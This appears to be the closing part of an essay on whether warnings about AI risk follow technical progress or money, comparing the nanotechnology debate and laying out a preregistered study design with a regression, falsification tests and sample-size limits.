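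Financial interests may even have encouraged scientists to reassure the public. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative and co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, argued that such machines were physically impossible and accused Drexler of frightening children. Smalley also had scientific objections, so his motives are as hard to establish as those of any AI executive.

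The comparison cannot test whether warnings follow technology because the dangerous machines never came close to existing. Researchers saw no alarming results, so they had no reason to become more worried as funding grew. The spending figures are also doubtful, since agencies and universities gave the fashionable label to chemistry research already under way.

### A study plan

For a study to help settle whether warnings follow technology or money, researchers have to state how they define booms, which lags they will test and which warnings they will count before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise they can keep adjusting these choices until the results support the hypothesis they favour.

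The data would cover every month from January 2015. Researchers would collect warnings from a list of sources fixed in advance, and coders would sort the speakers into company chiefs, employees, former employees and outsiders. Prospectuses and annual reports would go in a separate file. A warning that mainly responds to another from the previous two weeks would count as part of the same episode. To track technical progress, a panel that has not seen the dates of the warnings would list major results and incidents, each with the earliest date insiders could have known about it. To track money, the study would record when companies began planning each funding round or share listing and when they completed it.

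The main test would be a regression for counts:

log(expected episodes) = log(number of researchers) + a + b × progress + c × money

Here progress is the number of results and incidents in the current month and the two before it, and money is the number of funding events planned or completed in the same three months. The first term adjusts for the growth of the field, and a is a constant. The study would estimate b and c separately for people with and without a financial stake. The equation omits news coverage because technical advances increase coverage, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

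An effect would count only if one more event raised the expected number of episodes by at least 20% and the result exceeded those from 95% of the sets of placebo dates. An estimate too imprecise to rule such an effect in or out would count neither for nor against a hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Technology | After unplanned incidents, people without a stake warn no more than around placebo dates |
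| Money | After funding events without technical news, people with a stake warn no more than people without one |
| Attention | Episodes per researcher rise in booms by as large a proportion as news coverage does |
| Advertising | Investment after warnings is no higher than after placebo dates, once recent progress is taken into account |

A financial stake can also discourage people from warning, so the money hypothesis needs a second prediction. If stakes mostly have this effect, people who hold them should warn less than others as valuations rise, and warn more once they have sold their shares. Writing down both predictions beforehand prevents a researcher from treating every possible result as proof that money influences warnings.

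Sample size would be the main constraint. Detecting a fairly large effect takes 35 to 40 independent episodes if the study tests only one cause. If progress and investment are correlated at 0.8, estimating their separate effects with the same precision takes very roughly 100. A decade of AI warnings may not contain that many episodes after coders merge warnings that prompted one another, so the study might have to add warnings from other countries and fields.

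Anyone designing such a study in December 2026 also knows what happened in September, and will find it hard to avoid choosing definitions that fit those events. The fairest test would therefore use events that have not happened yet. OpenAI still plans to list its shares, and the money and advertising hypotheses predict more warnings from its executives in the months before the listing. Anthropic's employees will probably be free to sell their shares from about the middle of May 2027. If resignations and warnings increased in the following weeks without a new incident to explain them, that would suggest people had kept quiet because they held shares they could not yet sell.
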